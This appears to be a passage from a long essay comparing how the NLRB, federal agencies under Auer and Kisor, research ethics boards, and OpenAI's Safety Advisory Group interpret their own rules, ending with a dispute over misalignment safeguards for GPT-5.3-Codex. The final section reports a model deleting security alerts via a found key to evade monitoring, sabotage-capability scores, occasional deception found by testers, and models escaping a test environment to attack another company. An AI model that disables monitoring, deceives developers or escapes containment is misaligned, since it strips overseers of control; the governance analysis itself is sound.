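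Even with three votes, the Board needs a suitable case. In March it declined to reconsider *Cemex*, a 2023 decision that made it easier for unions to gain recognition, because the employer had raised the question in the wrong kind of proceeding, according to National Law Review's *Cemex Survives* (2026). The Board's general counsel, who decides which complaints to prosecute, has since said she is looking for cases in which to challenge other precedents.

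In May 2026 a group of resident assistants at Stanford University, undergraduates who work in student housing, petitioned for an election to unionize about 450 people. In September a regional director found that they were employees and added that she had to follow Board precedent. Stanford asked the Board to distinguish or overrule the Columbia decision. The group then withdrew its petition because it feared that the Board would agree with Stanford, but the university did not drop its request. The Board rejected the request on 12 November, and *NLRB Rejects Stanford's Student Union Challenge* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Board noted the withdrawal.

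The Columbia decision therefore still stands, but the Board has not endorsed it. Unions had withdrawn petitions for the same reason in 2017–2018 and 2024–2025. Stone Sweet's cycle of dispute and ruling stops when people don't bring their disputes to the third party, and unions have used that to protect a ruling they like. The resident assistants gave up their own election to do this. Stanford's graduate workers also depend on the decision (Tu 2026, *Labor Board dismisses request to reconsider Columbia ruling*), and their current contract expires in 2027.

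The new majority did change another standard that September, the one for deciding when an employee who behaves abusively during union activity loses legal protection. A Board with a Republican majority had adopted a standard that favored employers in 2020, and a Democratic majority overruled it in 2023 in a case against the company Lion Elastomers. A federal appeals court threw out the 2023 decision because the company had not had a chance to argue about the change, which the court called a "bait-and-switch". According to National Law Review's *The First Domino Falls* (2026), the Board then held that the court's ruling had revived the 2020 standard. Its only Democrat, David Prouty, objected that the majority was overruling precedent while claiming to obey a court. The majority had a respectable argument, since a decision that a court has thrown out no longer overrules anything. But Prouty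 was defending the Board's long practice of keeping its own reading of the law for the rest of the country when one regional court disagrees.

### Agencies that interpret their own regulations

In these labor cases the Board was interpreting a statute that Congress wrote, but agencies also interpret regulations they wrote themselves. In *Bowles v. Seminole Rock & Sand Co.* (1945), a dispute over wartime price limits on crushed stone, the Supreme Court said that courts should accept an agency's reading of its own regulation unless that reading was "plainly erroneous or inconsistent with the regulation".

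The Court repeated this in *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), a dispute over overtime pay for police sergeants in St. Louis, and accepted a reading that the Secretary of Labor had presented in a legal brief. *Revisiting Seminole Rock* (2018) notes that the unanimous Court did not seem to consider the decision momentous. Lawyers now call the practice *Auer deference*.

The law professor John Manning had already attacked this deference in the *Columbia Law Review* in 1996. He argued that when Congress writes a vague statute, it gives up power to whoever interprets the statute, but an agency that writes a vague regulation keeps that power if courts defer to its reading. For example, a safety agency could require ladders to be "adequately secured" instead of "tied at the top". It could then decide after an accident what the builder should have done, and later change its mind without asking for public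 comments. Manning concluded that deference rewards agencies for vague drafting, and he wanted courts to judge the meaning of regulations independently. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the *Auer* opinion, later agreed that the Court should abandon the doctrine.

If Manning is right, agencies write vaguer rules when they can expect deference, so federal rules should have become vaguer after *Auer*. Walters (2019), in *The Self-Delegation False Alarm*, tested this by applying linguistic measures of vagueness to a large collection of federal rules issued between 1982 and 2016. He found no measurable increase in vagueness, and by one measure the rules arguably became more specific. He attributed this to institutional pressures on agencies to write clearly and to the limits on how far ahead their drafters think.

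The result is good evidence against a large effect of *Auer* on drafting. It is weaker evidence about deference in general, because *Seminole Rock* had been law since 1945, long before the data begin. Agencies that already expected deference had less reason to change their drafting after *Auer* in 1997. Counting vague words may also miss the few provisions where an agency most wanted flexibility. And an agency can exploit a gap it left by accident, so Manning's concern about the power of self-interpretation still applies even if his prediction about drafting is wrong.

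Sunstein and Vermeule, who defended *Auer*, wrote of a "grave mismatch" between the heavy constitutional arguments against it and the modest practice of letting an agency clarify a word in its own regulation. Vermeule also warned that overruling *Auer* would call *Chenery* into question. *Does Kisor Really Threaten the Foundations of Administrative Law?* disputes this claim. The two doctrines can be separated because *Chenery* allows an agency to choose how it makes policy, subject to court review of the resulting order, while *Auer* governed how much weight the court gave the agency's reading of its own regulation during that review.

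### What an agency must show to get deference

The Supreme Court reconsidered *Auer* in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, wanted disability benefits backdated to his first claim in 1982. The Department of Veterans Affairs refused because his newly found service records were not "relevant" under its regulation, and a lower court deferred to that reading. The Supreme Court kept *Auer* by five votes to four, but sent Kisor's case back with stricter conditions. A court should now defer only if:

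- the regulation is genuinely ambiguous after the court has tried every ordinary method of interpretation, including its text, structure, history and purpose;
- the agency's reading is reasonable, meaning that it falls within the range of meanings that the ambiguity leaves open;
- the reading is the agency's official position, and not just the view of one of its staff;
- the reading draws on the agency's expertise in its field;
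- the reading reflects fair and considered judgment, so it cannot be an excuse invented for a lawsuit or an unfair surprise to people who relied on an earlier reading.

The last condition addresses the complaint about changing rules after the fact. The requirement of real ambiguity may determine the outcome of more cases, because a court that looks hard enough will often find one best meaning. When Kisor's case returned to the lower court, the judges found that "relevant" had only one reasonable meaning in the regulation, and Kisor lost again without any deference to the agency.

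In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a separate doctrine, *Chevron* deference, under which courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still give weight to an agency's view, especially one it has held consistently. That would help the Board little on student assistants, because it has changed its position on them. If the Columbia decision reached a federal court, the judges could settle the meaning of "employee" in a way that future Boards could not change.

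*Loper Bright* dealt with statutes and did not overrule *Kisor*, so courts still defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation when the *Kisor* conditions are met. That deference is less secure than before, because the Court relied on a provision of the Administrative Procedure Act that also requires judges to determine the meaning of agency actions. Four Justices had already wanted to end *Auer* deference in 2019. For now, an agency that meets the *Kisor* conditions can get more deference for its reading of a vague regulation than for its reading of an equally vague statute, which gives it an incentive to write vague regulations, as Manning described.

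## Research ethics boards at universities and hospitals

In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve most federally funded studies of people before they begin. The board reads the *protocol* (the researcher's written plan) and the consent form. It can approve the study, demand changes or reject it. American agencies publish the reasons for their decisions, and a losing party can usually ask a court to review them, but research review boards usually work without either check.

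The governing policy is the Common Rule, a regulation that many federal departments have adopted in the same words. Those departments make the rule together, and thousands of boards interpret it separately. The Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020) requires each board to have at least five members with varying backgrounds. Under the short list of approval criteria, the board must find, among other things, that the researchers have minimized the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits, and that participants will give informed consent. The rule does not define how much risk is reasonable for a given benefit.

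A board that refuses a study must give the researcher its reasons in writing, but it does not have to publish them. *Opening Closed Doors* (2018) reports that boards disclose little about how they work or what they decide. Maryland is unusual in letting anyone request the minutes of a board's meetings. The board must supply them within 30 days, with confidential material removed.

The government left these gaps on purpose. When Surgeon General William Stewart set up the system in 1966, he told universities in a memo that their "wisdom and sound professional judgment" would determine what counted as risk and as informed consent. The sociologist Laura Stark, who found the memo in the archives, writes in *Victims in Our Own Minds* (2007) that officials cared less about the content of the decisions than about moving responsibility for research subjects from the National Institutes of Health (NIH),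 which funded the work, to the institutions that did it. A board that decides what "risk" means in a particular study is therefore doing a job the government gave it, but the memo did not include an instruction to apply that decision to later studies.

### Precedents that members carry in their heads

To find out how boards decide, Stark interviewed a national sample of board chairs, then asked some of the most enthusiastic whether she could observe their meetings. Six boards had earlier turned her down when she approached them without an introduction. This time, three boards agreed to let her watch and record for a year, she told Inside Higher Ed.

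Stark found that board members compared new protocols with ones they had already handled and rarely reasoned from the broad terms of the Common Rule. Over time, these comparisons became shorthand rules that kept each board's decisions consistent. She called these rules *local precedents* because each board has its own.

Two ethics boards can apply the same federal provisions on consent differently because they remember different cases. Suppose a hospital's board once let a researcher take spoken consent from undocumented workers, because signed forms could have identified them. When another researcher proposes to interview drug users, the members remember that study and suggest spoken consent again. Another board remembers a study whose staff could not prove that anyone had agreed to take part, so it insists on signatures.

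Stark's example was a hypothetical study of whether companies screen out former convicts differently according to race. Researchers usually study this by sending testers who pose as applicants, so the employers cannot consent in advance. Eighteen boards gave "very different" responses to the proposal. Stark found the same reliance on local history in the experience of Devah Pager, a sociologist who needed several boards' approval for real research on employment discrimination.

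The evidence for local precedents is good but narrow. The relevant chapter of Stark's *Behind Closed Doors* (2011) draws on a survey of chairs, so the 18 responses probably show how chairs expected to handle the study, which is weaker evidence than 18 board votes. The three boards she observed had also volunteered, and she considered them among the better-functioning ones she had met.

Other research confirms that unwritten rules are common. *Opening Closed Doors* cites a 2002 analysis by Neal Dickert, Ezekiel Emanuel and Christine Grady of how 32 research organizations paid their subjects. Thirty-one had rules of thumb about payment, but only 12 had a written policy, so at least 19 relied on unwritten rules.

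An IRB's precedents depend on who its current members are, whereas Meta's Oversight Board publishes its decisions and treats them as highly persuasive. In the National Academies' *Multisite and Multidisciplinary Studies*, a record of a 2013 workshop, Stark says that boards whose members seldom change tend to develop inertia and notice a narrower set of problems. Boards with high turnover forget earlier decisions and are likely to treat similar protocols differently from one year to the next. *Managing What You Can't Measure* adds that boards have little access to their own past decisions and no way to learn from other boards' reasoning.

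This secrecy weakens Stone Sweet's cycle, in which people plan around the reasons for earlier rulings, because researchers cannot cite reasons they have never seen. Stark advises researchers to phone the board's administrators. Before she applied to the boards at Princeton and the NIH, their staff used their knowledge of earlier studies to tell her which concerns the members would have. Some institutions have also tried to record past decisions. Sunnybrook Health Sciences Centre in Toronto keeps a bank of decisions for internal use, and the University of Otago in New Zealand hosts a public archive, which a researcher can use to show a hesitant board that another board has approved the same method.

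### One protocol, many boards

When a study runs at several hospitals, each hospital's board has traditionally reviewed the same protocol, so researchers can compare the boards' decisions. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* followed two protocols through 35 boards. Of the 19 boards that received the first, 11 asked for no changes, seven wanted changes to the consent documents and two wanted to amend the protocol itself. Of the 16 that received the second, eight required changes to the consent documents and two recommended amending the protocol. Four of the 35 boards accepted another board's decision without their own review.

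Most of the requests concerned wording. The boards asked for 65 changes to the consent documents, 23 of them about readability, syntax, usage or grammar. Stark heard board members treat spelling mistakes as a sign that a researcher might also be careless with a dose.

Boards can also agree completely. In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, 14 hospitals submitted a standardized protocol for a study of improvements in care, and all 14 got approval without revisions, though only one relied on another institution's review. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* describes less uniform reviews of an observational study of patients with brain injuries at 66 centers in 18 countries. The main approval took one round of review in eight countries, two in six and three in four. The median time to get every required approval was 114 days. Differences between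 national laws explain some of the variation between countries, so local precedents cannot account for all of it.

These real protocols produced milder disagreement than Stark's hypothetical one, as Hart's account of open texture would predict, since a routine study is a plain case and a study that deceives employers is not. Local precedents should matter most for new or awkward methods, where the federal criteria give the least guidance. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* defends some variation because boards mostly refine acceptable studies and seldom have to stop outrageous ones, and several refinements can be reasonable. This defense is fair to any single board, but it does not help a researcher who receives conflicting instructions from two boards.

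### Ethics creep

Critics would worry less about variation between boards if the differences canceled out, but many think that boards as a whole have become more demanding. Haggerty made this argument about Canada in *Ethics Creep* (2004), while serving on a board there. *Creeping Ethical Regulation and the Strangling of Research* divides his thesis into extension, in which ethics review covers activities it previously did not, and intensification, in which review imposes more requirements on research it already covers.

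In the United States, C. K. Gunsalus and colleagues made a similar complaint about "mission creep" in a University of Illinois report. Universities had extended the federal rules to research without federal money, hoping to avoid scandals and lawsuits, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau. As a result, researchers sometimes had to submit extensive paperwork to justify routine surveys and interviews. In his history *Ethical Imperialism* (2010), Zachary Schrag blames the origins of the rules. *Research approvals iceberg* summarizes his argument that officials derived the regulation of social research largely from medical concerns, with little influence from social scientists.

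A university that decides to review unfunded studies is adopting its own policy, which it has the authority to do. *Regulating Human Research* gives a better example of interpretive drift. After a federal crackdown on compliance, local institutions reinterpreted the existing rules so cautiously that they required review of unfunded projects and even of projects that the rules exempted.

The critics have a weaker case when they say that the government meant the system only for medicine. Stark found a memo of December 1966 in which Stewart wrote that the policy covered all research on human subjects, "including investigations in the behavioral and social sciences". The policy therefore covered federally funded social research from its first year. The memo does not justify reviewing the unfunded and exempt projects that institutions added later.

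Defenders reply that the boards are applying old criteria to new risks. Stark points out that ideas of harm were already changing in the 1960s, when Congress held hearings on invasion of privacy and activists attacked psychological tests as a hidden form of discrimination. A board that now asks whether someone could re-identify people in an anonymous dataset is applying the word "risk" to a danger that earlier boards had less reason to consider. *Mission Creep* (2006), a blog post answering the Illinois report, argues more broadly that weighing risks against benefits serves only one of the three principles in the Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of research ethics behind the federal rules. The other two, respect for persons and justice, can be at stake in a study that harms nobody.

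This is a good reason for boards to ask new questions about studies they have to review anyway, but not a good reason to review exempt studies, because the rule-maker had already considered those categories and left them out.

### An override that works in one direction

An institution can correct its own board only for being too lenient. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution*, officials of a university or hospital may reject a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has refused. The Food and Drug Administration's regulations contain the same provision, which was still in force in June 2026, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by institution*. This protects research subjects when a hospital wants to push a study past its board to get grant money.

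The ten-point scale from the first section can show the effect, with the numbers now standing for the level of risk in a study. The board and the officials each have a limit, and the lower one applies. Suppose officials would accept anything up to 6. If the board accepts only up to 4, a study at 5 cannot go ahead, even though the officials would allow it. If the board accepts up to 8, the officials can still stop a study at 7.

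Officials can stop a study the board has approved but can't reverse a refusal, which can make precedents stricter over time even if the board has no bias. Suppose the board wrongly approves ten studies and wrongly refuses ten others, and officials notice half of each kind. They can stop five of the approved studies, but all ten refusals stand. Members then have five lenient mistakes and ten strict ones to remember when the next similar protocol arrives.

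The consequences of a mistake also encourage boards to be cautious. If a board approves a harmful study, people may be hurt, and the institution may face a lawsuit or a federal penalty. If it refuses a harmless one, the study does not happen and few people outside the institution hear about it. In one meeting that Stark recorded, members agreed to stretch the rules for a researcher they considered conscientious. No official would have punished them for refusing, but the chair remarked that if the approval caused a problem, they would have to apologize to the government and "get our hand slapped".

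But that board said yes, so boards can resist the pressure toward strictness. A refused researcher can revise the protocol and try again. An institution also chooses its board's members, which gives it some of the indirect control that an American president has over the National Labor Relations Board. Stark describes universities that set term limits or recruited researchers who had complained about review. One recruit, a statistician, joined to "set these people straight" and persuaded his colleagues to give advice on research design without demanding changes, though he came to think that he had a lot to learn as well. The comparisons of identical protocols cannot show whether the pressure toward strictness is stronger than these checks on it, because each comparison examined the boards at only one time.

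### What the 2018 revision changed

The federal departments published a revised Common Rule in January 2017, and it took effect the following year. The revision excluded oral history, journalism and biography from the definition of research, widened the exemptions for low-risk studies, and ended routine yearly re-review for many of the rest. The departments excluded oral history to override some boards, which had interpreted "research" to include historians' interviews. The change was slow, since the departments had first asked for comments on a revision in 2011. The revised Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2018) kept the section on review by the institution, so the institution's officials still cannot approve a study that a board has refused.

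The other large change was to have a single board review a study conducted at several sites. The NIH began to expect this in January 2018 for most multisite studies it funds, and the Common Rule has required it since January 2020 for most federally funded studies at several American sites. This was partly meant to save time and money. According to *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model*, Jerry Menikoff, who headed the federal office that oversees the boards, had also argued in 2010 that when many boards review one study, responsibility becomes so diffuse that subjects may be less safe.

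Pearl O'Rourke of Partners HealthCare in Boston, who had worked on a central board, told the 2013 workshop that requiring central review for all multisite research would be "unconscionable". Her network for research on neurological diseases had about 25 member centers but needed 57 agreements to settle who was responsible for what. When its first protocol went through, some centers still wanted their own boards to approve it. In *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US*, one interviewee said that a board told of another board's conclusion would answer, "We're going to go figure it out for ourselves."

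It is still unclear whether the requirement has improved decisions. The European brain injury study suggests that central review saves little time if other approvals remain. The main review was already central in 11 of the 18 countries, but 55% of the countries required a further approval, which could bring the total time to 535 days. American institutions still have similar duties, such as checking for conflicts of interest and radiation safety, and their officials can still refuse to take part.

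Using a single board prevents contradictory rulings on the same study, but it applies that board's local precedents at every site. Two similar studies can still get different answers if they go to different boards. The choice of board therefore matters more than it did, and some of the available boards are commercial. Stark warned in 2013 that study sponsors, who want research to move quickly, pay these boards. That gives commercial boards a reason to be lenient, whereas university boards are under pressure to be strict. It will also be harder to tell which pressure has more effect, because fewer protocols now go to multiple boards whose decisions could be compared.

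## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the GPT-5.3-Codex release

OpenAI's leaders appoint its internal safety reviewers and decide whether to amend the policy that the reviewers apply. They can also reject the reviewers' advice, whether it is to approve or to refuse, whereas a university cannot approve a study that its ethics board has refused.

That policy is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an example of a *safety framework*, which is an AI developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI uses it to track three kinds of capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which stated safeguards become mandatory. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate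 safeguards before deploying it. A model at the "Critical" level could create a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development. The framework covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### One path for readings and amendments

The Safety Advisory Group, which interprets the policy, consists of senior staff from different parts of the company. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the members for renewable one-year terms. The same person appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs.

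Before a release, staff test the model and send the Safety Advisory Group a report on its capabilities. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and can ask for more research if the evidence is thin. If it has, the group reads a second report and judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the group then sends its guidance to leadership, which makes the final decision. Leadership can accept risks that remain, and it can decide without the group. The board of directors can reverse leadership's decisions, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can review them and demand reports.

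Amendments to the framework follow the same process. The group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides, subject to the board. Unlike the International Accounting Standards Board, OpenAI's leadership does not need a special majority or a period of public comment.

The group seems to have the last word only on whether the framework covers a model, because it makes the "final determination" when that is unclear. But an appendix gives leadership "all final decisions", so even this power is doubtful. The question in February 2026 was which safeguards a threshold requires, and no clause specifically assigns the job of resolving doubts about that.

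Suppose the group prefers 8 and leadership prefers 5 on the ten-point scale from the first section, with higher numbers now meaning stricter safeguards. Leadership can get 5 by rejecting the group's reading of the text or, if the text clearly requires 8, by amending it. A board that prefers 7 could restore stricter safeguards, but only if it learns of the decision and is willing to overrule the chief executive. The group can therefore shift the policy through interpretation only if leadership at least tolerates the shift, whereas the Appellate Body moved WTO policy away from what some members wanted. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the framework, advised readers to expect OpenAI to do "whatever leadership wants" and doubted that the group, the committee or the board would successfully object.

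A company that can amend its policy so easily may still prefer to reinterpret it, because it can then present the requirement as unchanged and apply the new interpretation to what it has already done. An amendment would openly change the requirement, and only from a certain date.

### A condition in the next column

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software, on 5 February 2026. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), chief executive Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the report OpenAI published with the model on its tests, risks and safeguards, was more cautious. It stated that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but could not rule it out, and would treat it as High.

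The framework sets out what follows in a table, with separate columns for the capability threshold, the associated risk and the safeguards. For High cyber capability, the safeguards column has four items:

- security controls that meet the High standard;
- safeguards against misuse, for external deployment;
- safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment;
- contributions to better policies and tools for cyberdefense.

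The dispute concerned the third item, misalignment safeguards, which protect against a model that works against its developers, for instance by deceiving them or disabling the software that monitors it. The only stated condition for these safeguards is large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI never defined "large-scale", but it did not argue in its defense that its internal use was small.

OpenAI relied on a condition in the risk column. One passage there concerns attackers who could use a model to launch more attacks. The other begins with the condition, "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a cyberattack, without human direction. The passage describes a model that could bypass monitoring or break out of a sandbox, a closed environment for running software, and so compromise OpenAI's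 ability to track all its other risks.

A museum workshop could have the same problem with a safety notice. The "hazard" column lists fainting from solvent fumes in poorly ventilated rooms, while the "precaution" column requires a mask whenever staff use solvents. Two conservators could both cite the notice, one for always wearing a mask because the precaution has no exceptions, and the other for working without one beside an open window because the hazard is absent.

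OpenAI read its table the way the second conservator reads the notice, and the framework gives this reading some support. The heading of the safeguards column includes the term "risk-specific". To choose safeguards, staff must first identify how a risk could plausibly arise in a deployment, then look for measures that address it. A safeguard against a risk serves no purpose if the model lacks the autonomy that makes the risk real.

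The wording of the safeguards column favors the first conservator. Two of its four items have their own conditions, about external and internal deployment, so the drafters knew how to limit a requirement there, but they did not mention autonomy.

Long-range autonomy also has its own row in a second table, for capabilities that OpenAI thought needed more research before it could set firm thresholds. The listed response is to require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. If that row already covers an autonomous model with High cyber capability, the item in the cyber row adds little unless it also applies to models without long-range autonomy. OpenAI could answer that the second table lists only "potential" responses, and that the cyber row makes one of them a firm requirement.

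Appendix C.2 of the framework is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It lists five claims that OpenAI can use to show that it has dealt with the risk from a misaligned model. One is that the model lacks the capability to act autonomously, which the appendix suggests proving with evaluations of long-range autonomy. OpenAI would not need this claim if models without that capability were already exempt from the requirement to address misalignment risk. OpenAI describes the appendix as illustrative, so it cannot settle the matter, but it suggests that the drafters saw lack of autonomy as something OpenAI would have to prove.

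The two readings therefore differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof. If the requirement is unconditional, OpenAI has to show that the model lacks autonomy or establish another of the five claims. If it applies only when the model has autonomy, OpenAI can do without the safeguards until there is evidence of autonomy. The burden of proof decides the result when the tests are poor, whereas good tests would usually lead to the same result under either reading.

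### "Our intended meaning"

OpenAI wrote in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that High cyber capability always required these safeguards for internal deployment. It said the "intended meaning" was that they are needed when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and promised to make this more explicit in future versions. OpenAI also wrote that it did not yet have evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had the necessary autonomy or was inclined to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's control.

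In the same part of the card, OpenAI admitted that it had no robust evaluations of long-range autonomy and no settled threshold for it. It had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a public test of how well models complete tasks by typing commands. It had also been monitoring its models' internal use for five months, but only after the fact. OpenAI conceded that such monitoring does not prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report".

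These admissions matter because they suggest how OpenAI would have fared if the requirement had applied. The system card contains some evidence on each of the five claims in Appendix C.2:

| Claim that OpenAI could make | Evidence in the system card |
|---|---|
| The model cannot act autonomously | Substitute tests only, and no settled threshold |
| It has sound values | Internal monitoring suggested a low propensity for misalignment, but outside testers found occasional deception |
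| It follows instructions | In one set of outside tests, it often gave up or asked for hints against instructions |
| People and software oversee it effectively | Monitoring after the fact, which OpenAI called inadequate for this purpose |
| Its environment keeps it from causing harm | Sandboxes for Codex products, with network access off by default |

The evidence in the table is not a full safeguards report. OpenAI would have needed only enough claims to cover each plausible route to severe harm. The public card also leaves out sensitive details, so the company may have had better evidence internally. But OpenAI said that the requirement did not apply, rather than that it had met it, so its case depended on the model's lack of autonomy.

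### How much the model could do alone

OpenAI's own tests had produced some evidence of autonomy. In Cyber Range, models attack simulated computer networks, and a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, while the previous Codex model passed eight. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex had to control a machine over an unreliable connection, test which channels worked and recover when they failed. OpenAI called the model's success a sign of "stronger long-horizon control" and wrote that the overall results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

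Another scenario came close to the danger described in the risk column. The model set off too many security alerts, so the exercise blocked it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used the key to delete the alerts, and finished the task. After OpenAI fixed the flaw, the model kept trying similar methods without success. This shows that the model could disable monitoring without being told how, but not that it would act against its developers unprompted, since evading defenses was the purpose of the exercise.

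The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the model by using it to look for flaws in real software, and observed novel results after tens of hours of analysis.

Other evidence suggests that the model could not carry out a High-level cyberattack by itself. OpenAI's simulated networks had no active defenders and fewer distractions than real ones. The model solved none of the multi-stage attacks that the security company Irregular tested it on under more realistic constraints.

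A third group of testers, Apollo Research, gave the model an average score of 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage the training of another model, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. The tasks were short and the instructions explicitly asked for sabotage, so the score provides little evidence about autonomy over long periods. But Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely on a model's inability to do harm, which was the kind of argument OpenAI was using.

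These results neither establish long-range autonomy nor rule it out. OpenAI described its evidence on High cyber capability the same way, but there it treated the model as having reached the threshold. If it had applied the same caution to autonomy, it would have had to provide the misalignment safeguards even under its own reading. One can defend the difference by noting that GPT-5.3-Codex had passed every test OpenAI had set as an indicator of High cyber capability, while no equivalent test existed for autonomy, but accepting this defense would reward a developer for not having built the test.

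### The accusation and the reply

Five days after the release, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. The group argued that the model had triggered the High threshold and that OpenAI had not put the required misalignment safeguards in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It also considered this a possible violation of SB 53, a new California law that requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks.

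The group also challenged OpenAI under OpenAI's own reading of the rules, saying the company could not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, since a less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rules really were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model. Tyler Johnston, who founded the group, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company can adopt almost any plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

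Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, rejected OpenAI's claim that its criteria were ambiguous. He had read the documents and said the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". In his view, OpenAI was making this claim instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". A spokesperson said GPT-5.3-Codex had gone through the company's full testing and governance process. The model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in the substitute tests, and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that conclusion. OpenAI maintained that the Midas Project had misread the framework and pointed out that the system card explained the intended meaning.

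This is a serious answer to the charge that OpenAI ignored its own policy. The company had considered the question, published its interpretation on the day of the release, and disclosed the weaknesses in its evidence, so critics could find most of what they needed in OpenAI's own document. The answer is weaker on timing. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote in the system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that it expected models to cross the High cyber threshold "in the near future". That gave it about three months to check what the threshold would require, and its amendment procedure was quick enough to change the text in that time.

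The Safety Advisory Group's role is also less clear than the reply suggests. The spokesperson said the group confirmed a judgment about what the model could do. The system card reports the group's finding that the safeguards against cyber misuse were sufficient. Neither statement shows whether the group was asked what the third item meant, or whether the group or leadership decided that autonomy was a condition.

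### OpenAI's note under the *Kisor* conditions

American judges face a similar problem when an agency explains what it meant by its own regulation. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie*, they defer to the agency only if the five conditions described earlier are met. Those conditions do not bind private companies, and no court has applied them to OpenAI's note, but they can help readers judge how far to trust an organization's interpretation of its own rules.

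A court would first have to find the text genuinely ambiguous. On this point, the best evidence for OpenAI is *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, because its author was hostile to the company and had no reason to help it. According to the review, High cyber capability "probably" required misalignment safeguards, and a footnote said it was "not clear" whether that requirement also depended on long-range autonomy. Calvin was therefore wrong to suggest that the text would leave a careful reader in no doubt.

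But a judge would try the ordinary methods of interpretation first, and most of them favor the critics. The safeguards column states other conditions but not one about autonomy, and Appendix C.2 treats lack of autonomy as a claim to prove. The framework's history also favors the critics. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its account of the threat from long-range autonomy was not yet mature, so long-range autonomy is an unlikely condition for a firm requirement. OpenAI's best argument is from purpose, because its reading matches the safeguard to the risk. A judge could reasonably find that the ambiguity remains, but the unconditional reading is better.

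If the text is ambiguous, OpenAI's reading is reasonable, because it uses words from the same row of the table and gives them a sensible function. But the note does not specify how much evidence of autonomy is enough. A reader could accept that autonomy is a condition and still think OpenAI should have to rule it out.

The note qualifies as an official position because OpenAI published it in a formal safety document, a spokesperson repeated it, and the company promised to write it into the framework.

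OpenAI's expertise supports only part of the reading. The company knows far more than a judge would about whether a model needs long-range autonomy to escape monitoring, so its view that the two capabilities are dangerous in combination deserves weight. But what the drafters meant by a column in a table is an ordinary question about language, not a technical one. OpenAI also admitted that it lacked good methods for detecting autonomy, where expertise would help most.

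Fair and considered judgment is the hardest condition for OpenAI to meet. In its favor, the note appeared before the Midas Project's accusation, so OpenAI did not invent it to answer a complaint, and it did not reverse any earlier interpretation the company had published. But OpenAI announced the reading just when the requirement would first have applied, and the reading removed an obstacle to using a product it was about to sell. OpenAI cited no drafts or earlier statements to show that it had intended this meaning in 2025. People who had relied on the published safeguards learned of the reading on the day OpenAI used it. An agency that behaved this way would have trouble convincing a judge that its reading was more than a convenient rationalization.

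Since all the conditions must be met, OpenAI would probably not get deference. A judge would then decide the meaning independently, and might still agree with the company's reading. Even if granted, deference would not have settled the factual dispute about the model's autonomy.

### What happened to the text

Nolan asked the California Attorney General's office whether it was investigating. The office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nolan's second article, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (2026), returned to the dispute in July but mentioned no action by a regulator. In August, state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, but their letter, released by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), concerned a July breach in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked another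 company, Hugging Face. There is no public sign that a regulator ruled on the February reading, though a confidential investigation remains possible.

A regulator would also have had to decide which document the law required OpenAI to follow. The Midas Project based its accusation on the Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI identifies a separate, undated document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under the California law. In that document, OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which may go beyond legal requirements. If the *Frontier Governance Framework* was already in force in February, OpenAI could have broken the Preparedness Framework without breaking the law.

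The separate document also has a stricter amendment rule. The legal department oversees changes, and OpenAI must present material ones to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. It must then publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days. The Preparedness Framework sets no such deadline. OpenAI published its February interpretation of the framework as a note in a system card.

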